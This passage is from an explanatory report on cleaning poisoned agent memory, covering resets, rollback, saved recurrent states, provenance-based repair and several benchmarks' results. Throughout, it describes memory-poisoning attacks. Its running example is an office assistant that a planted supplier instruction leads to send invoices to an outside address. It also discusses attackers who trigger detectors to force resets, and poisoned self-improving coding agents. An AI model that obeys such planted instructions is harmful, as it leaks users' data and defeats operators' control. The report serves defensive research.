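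OWASP has also released software for this kind of screening. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026), the program sits between an agent and its memory and checks every read and write against a set of detectors and the operator's policy. It therefore covers content that enters memory by routes a check on user messages would miss, though the detectors still have to recognise false facts that look ordinary.

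## Resetting, rolling back and repairing stored state

Suppose the user notices on Friday that the office assistant has been sending invoices to an outside address. Screening the supplier's next document won't remove the instruction, which is already in memory. The operator needs to clean the store, and there are four basic policies for doing so.

| Policy | What poison survives | What useful information is lost |
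|---|---|---|
| Reset on a schedule or at the end of a session | Poison that acts before the reset, or sits in a store the reset doesn't cover | Everything in the store, even if there was no attack |
| Reset when an alarm fires | Every attack the detector misses | Everything in the store, including after false alarms |
| Rollback to a saved version | Poison that was already in the saved version | Everything learned since then |
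| Selective removal | Copies and later entries that nobody traces to the source | Genuine content mixed with the poison, and anything removed by mistake |

There is little research on rolling back or repairing stored state. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on agents with persistent state and found more about storing and retrieving state than about recovering it. They call rollback the rarest capability.

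### Scheduled resets and alarms

If the software emptied the assistant's memory every night, the supplier's instruction from Monday could not affect Friday's invoice. But every morning the user would have to repeat the rule against sending invoices outside the company, unless the operator moved it into the standing instructions. A weekly reset would erase useful memories less often but give the attacker more time. Poison that arrived at a random moment would last three and a half days on average, and the supplier's instruction could easily last from Monday to Friday.

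A reset also leaves poisoned content in any store it doesn't empty. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, attacks often reached the next session through files and other saved state, even though the conversation history was gone.

Resetting only when an alarm fires preserves more stored state when alarms are rare, but it depends on the detector's accuracy. If only one document in 1,000 were hostile, nearly all of SpectralGuard's alarms would be false, so the operator would often empty the store needlessly and still miss some attacks.

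Resetting the state after an alarm can also help an attacker who wants to erase information. If the supplier's document contains a trigger meant to make the assistant forget the user's rule, the reset itself erases the rule. An attacker could even write text that the detector is sure to recognise, just to cause the reset. An alarm should therefore lead to a rollback, which removes the poison and restores the rule.

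Rollback requires a version saved before the poison arrived. With nightly copies, restoring Thursday's version would bring back the supplier's instruction. The operator would have to restore Sunday's, then either lose the week's legitimate changes or replay them from a log. Ding and colleagues list rollback as a new attack surface. An attacker who could trigger a rollback might undo a correction the user had made or restore a permission the user had withdrawn.

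### Saving a recurrent state before each document

For a recurrent model, the operator can save a copy of the state just before each untrusted document:

1. The model reads the operator's instructions and the user's messages, and the software copies the resulting state.
2. The model reads the document and answers the user's question about it.
3. The software restores the copy, and the model reads only the trusted text that came after the document.

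If $h_0$ is the saved state, $v$ is the later trusted text and $F$ is the whole model's update, the clean state is

$$h_{\text{clean}} = F(h_0, v)$$

Replay is exact in every layer, unlike subtracting the document's contribution, because the model processes $v$ again. It also reverses erasure, because the user's rule is still in $h_0$ at its original strength.

The copies are small. Mamba-2.8B has 64 layers, 5,120 channels in each layer and 16 values in each channel:

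$$64 \times 5{,}120 \times 16 = 5{,}242{,}880$$

At two bytes per value, a copy of the recurrent state takes 10.5 MB. The last four inputs to each channel add another 2.6 MB. The size doesn't depend on how much text the model has processed. The KV cache of Pythia-2.8B, a transformer of the same size, grows by about 0.33 MB per token, so 10.5 MB would hold the cache for only about 32 tokens. Saving one copy for each of 100 untrusted documents in a session would take about 1.3 GB, and the software could delete the copies when the session ended.

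Replay takes one pass through the later trusted text, but deciding which text to trust is harder. The assistant's own replies may repeat the supplier's address, so the software would have to leave them out or generate them again. Without those replies, some of the user's messages, such as "yes", can be hard to interpret.

Restoring the state also discards everything from the document, including the parts the user needed. The software could carry over a few checked values, such as the invoice total and the due date. A free-text summary would be riskier because it could bring back the hostile instruction.

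For a hybrid model, the software must also cut the KV cache back to the length it had when the software saved the copy, which is easy because the cache's earlier entries don't change. If the software reset only the recurrent state, the supplier's line would remain in the cache, and the experiments on Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1 suggest that the model might also lose the response style the operator had set.

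Fast weights allow the same approach, using a saved copy of the weights instead of the state. TMEM already starts each episode with an empty adapter, which amounts to a scheduled reset.

### Resets studied for long-text performance

Some researchers have tested resets in recurrent language models to improve performance on long texts rather than to counter poisoning. *Hardware-aligned Hierarchical Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-term Memory Access* (2025) combines Mamba with attention in models of 370 million parameters. Without resets during training, these hybrids predicted text worse at 64,000 tokens than at 16,000. Training with resets helped them handle texts longer than those in training, but made them worse at the training lengths. The paper's explanation is that a reset forces the model to retrieve information from the text itself, so it can't learn shortcuts through the recurrent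 state.

*Stuffed Mamba* (2024) studies the opposite problem, a model that can't forget. It tests Mamba-2 on texts longer than those it was trained on and attributes the failure to states that are too large. Neither paper involves an attacker, so neither measures whether a reset removes poison or how much of a user's instructions it erases.

Security tests of such resets are hard to find, though some may exist. CLASP flags suspicious text and SpectralGuard blocks it, but neither repairs a state that an attack has already corrupted. A full reset returns a pure recurrent model to the zero state from which it starts every prompt. The performance results suggest more caution with a hybrid, because an empty recurrent state alongside a full cache may never have occurred in its training. An operator would need to check the hybrid's ordinary accuracy after such a reset, as well as its safety.

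### Why deleting the original entry isn't enough

Deleting the supplier's entry from agent memory can leave copies of the outside address elsewhere. Suppose the assistant used the entry on Tuesday to write a summary of the company's invoicing practice, and on Wednesday saved a reusable procedure based on that summary. Both now contain the address. The assistant may also have added it to a customer's record, where a later session would find it and treat it as separate confirmation.

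In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) call this the cascade update problem. They tested how six memory systems, including Mem0, Graphiti and A-MEM, respond when someone deletes or corrects a source or changes a tool's interface. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items remained available to the agent, and at least 92% of later actions still relied on invalid information. These were ordinary updates, not attacks, but poison would spread through the same links.

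MemoRepair first withdraws everything derived from the source. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining material and returns an item to use only if the item passes its checks and everything it depends on has also been repaired. If the provenance records are complete, no affected item stays available, a result that follows from the design rather than from experiments.

Repair doesn't recover all the useful information. After deletions, the method restored 22.4% of the items it considered repairable on one benchmark and 5.1% on another. Attempting every possible repair would have raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%. Many derived items can't be rebuilt without the deleted source.

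The guarantee also fails quickly if provenance links are missing. Zhao and colleagues removed links at random and measured how many affected items stayed available. The last column gives a simple formula that fits their results, where $p$ is the share of missing links.

| Links missing, $p$ | Affected items still available | $1-(1-p)^{19}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
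| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

The system behaves as if it can withdraw an item only when 19 separate links are all intact. A real memory system that recorded 95% of its links would therefore leave most of the poison in place.

Withdrawing entries doesn't change what the agent has learned in its weights. In one test, a trained adapter scored only 12.5% on suppressing the withdrawn content after MemoRepair cleaned the store. Adding a step that trained the adapter to forget raised the score to 86.4%. Retraining from the remaining data reached 91.8% but took 8.4 times as much computation as the forgetting step.

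Agents that rewrite their own code have a similar problem. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes coding agents that improve themselves using a poisoned benchmark and stay contaminated after the benchmark is gone. Cleaning such an agent with another benchmark looks difficult, especially if the defender doesn't know how the poisoned one worked, though the paper doesn't rule it out. An operator who has an earlier copy of the agent could restore it, but would lose every improvement made since.

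### PurgeBench scores recovery

Munirathinam's PurgeBench benchmark tests how well a procedure cleans a store with 30 poisoned entries. The entries fall into five classes: direct, laundered, entangled, dormant and procedural. An entangled entry hides an instruction inside a genuine memory from a trusted source, as in the assistant's merged note about invoice layout and the outside address.

The recovery score combines eradication ($ER$), how much useful memory remains ($UR$), and resistance to the poison coming back ($RR$), each on a scale from 0 to 1:

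$$RC = \frac{2 \times ER \times UR}{ER + UR} \times RR$$

Suppose a procedure removes 24 of the 30 entries, keeps 90% of the useful memories and scores 0.9 for resistance. The fraction is $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 / 1.7 = 0.847$, and the final score is 0.76. Doing nothing scores zero because $ER$ is zero, and wiping the store scores zero because $UR$ is zero.

The best of seven procedures, which deleted every entry from an untrusted source, scored 0.64. The content detectors in OWASP's Agent Memory Guard scored 0.036 when used for the same job. If $ER$ is the share of entries removed, a procedure that removed one poisoned entry, lost nothing useful and let nothing return would score 0.065, so the detectors achieved almost nothing. This is because they check for typical injection phrases and leaked secrets, and these entries were plausible false statements.

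No automatic procedure removed the entangled entries without destroying useful memory. Munirathinam's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. Deleting entries by source would miss a false memory saved under the user's name, and would delete a supplier's genuine facts along with the false one.

Munirathinam built the benchmark, the winning procedure and memorywire, the memory format that supplies the source labels, and acknowledges that this is a self-evaluation. Most of the software is open source, but the review interface has a "Pro" version under a more restrictive licence. The gap between 0.64 and 0.036 is large enough that the direction of the difference is probably right, but an independent test on a different set of poison would be stronger evidence than either number.

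### MemSecBench tests attack and repair together

*MEMSECBENCH* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent test. The researchers work at universities and research institutes in China and propose no repair method of their own. Their benchmark has 310 cases from coding and science, daily life and office work. They ran each case once in 24 configurations, combining two agents (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three language models.

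In each case, the agent first encounters hostile content during an ordinary task and may save it. The researchers then make two copies of the poisoned memory. With one copy, the agent does a later task in which the poison could cause a specific harm. With the other, it receives a general request to repair its memory that doesn't identify the poison.

Averaged over the configurations, the agent wrote something to memory in 91.1% of cases, and the hostile content was in the store in 84.2%. The agent later recalled that content in 76.1% of cases, based a decision on it in 53.7%, and completed the whole attack in 50.3%. The largest drop, about 22 percentage points, came between recalling the content and basing a decision on it.

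In 86.3% of the poisoned cases, the repair removed or neutralised the poison. In only 62.5% did every required useful memory remain. These figures, with the 56.1% of cases that met both conditions, give four outcomes:

| Outcome of the repair | Share of poisoned cases |
|---|---|
| Poison gone, useful memories intact | 56.1% |
| Poison gone, at least one required memory lost | 30.2% |
| Poison remains, useful memories intact | 6.4% |
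| Poison remains, at least one required memory lost | 7.3% |

An evaluation that checked only whether the poison was gone would have counted the second row as a success. In the office example, the assistant might stop sending copies to the supplier's address but also lose the rule against sending invoices outside the company, leaving it open to the next attack.

The choice of memory system affected repair much more than it affected the attack. The next table shows the results averaged over the three language models.

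| Memory system | OpenClaw: attack completed | OpenClaw: fully repaired | Hermes: attack completed | Hermes: fully repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 52% | 68% | 53% | 45% |
| Mem0 | 44% | 62% | 57% | 51% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43% | 60% | 55% | 41% |
| A-MEM | 50% | 90% | 48% | 31% |

A-MEM had both the best and the worst repair rates, depending on which agent used it. An operator therefore can't conclude from these results that a memory system is safe, and would have to test it with the agent in use.

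The repair test is demanding because nobody tells the agent what to remove. But it is easier than a real clean-up in one respect, because repair begins right after the poison enters memory, before later sessions can copy it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged nearly all the stages while also being one of the three models under test, and it agreed with human reviewers on about 91% of a sample. Judging errors can't easily explain the 30-point loss of useful memory, but some of the smaller differences between configurations may come from them.

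### Dependency-guided rollback

When someone has already identified the faulty entries, the software can trace what they affected. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, propose the following procedure:

1. The agent records which memories, claims and tool results it used at each step, and the software turns these records into a graph.
2. Starting from the faulty entries, the software follows the links to everything they may have affected.
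3. It keeps an affected item if at least one unaffected source also supports it.
4. It deletes the faulty entries, sets aside unsupported memories that repeat their false details, and reruns only the steps the final answer depends on.

They built a benchmark of 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The faults are poisoned entries, outdated facts, facts about the wrong user and inaccurate summaries. The main tests used GPT-4o. A case counted as recovered if the agent gave the correct answer after the repair. The researchers then loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent, asked the last question again, and counted how often recovered cases went wrong. Multiplying the recovery rate by the share of recovered cases that stayed correct gives a rough figure for lasting recovery.

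| Method | Recovered | Wrong again, of those recovered | Lasting recovery | Useful memories kept | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full memory reset | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Deleting the memories used in affected steps | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| A language model plans the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% | 5.7 |
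| The same, but rerunning nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% | 24.0 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the first column, where their method performs best. On lasting recovery, it does slightly worse than asking a language model to plan the repair, though it needs fewer model calls. Rerunning nearly everything works best but needs four times as many calls.

This weakness matters less for attacks than it does on average. The method recovered 81.0% of the cases with poisoned entries, and none of the recovered cases failed again. Most of the repeat failures involved out-of-date facts, where 78.1% of the recovered cases failed on the second try. The researchers also adapted 50 cases from another benchmark. All had poisoned entries, and most had several. The method recovered 68.0% of these cases, compared with 6.0% for a full reset.

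The experiments provide less evidence about copies than the design would suggest. In the main benchmark, the software examined 143 derived memories, judged that 141 had independent support, and set none aside. Repairing the store therefore mostly meant deleting the entries the researchers had already identified and regenerating the steps that had produced them. None of the comparison methods simply deletes those entries and reruns the last request, a comparison that would have shown how much the tracing contributes.

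The rule for keeping items could also let poison through, because one unaffected source is enough to keep an item even if it supports only part of it. If the assistant merged the supplier's address into a note about invoice layout, the user's genuine layout preference would count as support and the whole note could stay.

As with PurgeBench, the researchers built both the benchmark and the method. Their claims cover only the state that the agent maintains. Rollback can't recall an invoice that the assistant has already sent, and rerunning a step that sends email could send the same message twice.

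Repeating one question is also a limited test of recovery. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that a single success is enough to prove an attack is possible, but a claim of recovery has to cover every later situation in which the poison might take effect. Their survey found little evidence on repairing derived items or on whether a repaired agent stays clean once it resumes learning.

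### When replay works and when it falls back

*Selective Revocation and Replay*, a small self-published study by Uyar, compares most of these policies on the same attacks. It uses eight sequences of tasks, with a scripted agent in place of a language model. An attacker plants an instruction in the first session, the agent accumulates useful information in the second, and the repair follows. Later sessions test whether the attack still works and whether the agent remembers a useful fact.

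Every repair method, including deleting the original source, stopped the open attacks. Only rollback and selective replay let the agent answer the later question about the useful fact, with 75% accuracy. Accuracy was zero after deletion or a full reset, but it was also zero with no repair, so the test doesn't show that deletion or a reset destroyed the information.

When the agent retrieved separate memories, selective replay needed 9 model calls and rollback needed 17. Uyar then repeated two of the sequences three times each with a real model, Qwen2.5-14B. The attack worked in all six runs without a repair and in none of the six with selective replay. The agent remembered the useful fact every time after replay.

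Uyar also gives the conditions under which replay is guaranteed to remove the poison's influence. All influence between sessions has to pass through recorded items, the provenance records have to be complete, the list of suspects has to include every hostile source, and replaying the same input has to produce the same result. The argument also applies to a recurrent state restored from a saved copy, if the replayed text contains nothing the model wrote under the poison's influence.

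Selective replay lost its advantage when the agent kept a single rolling summary instead of separate memories. Each new summary builds on the previous one, much as a recurrent state does, so one hostile document can affect every later one. In every such case with an open attack, Uyar's software restored a saved version and replayed what followed, which took the full 17 calls.
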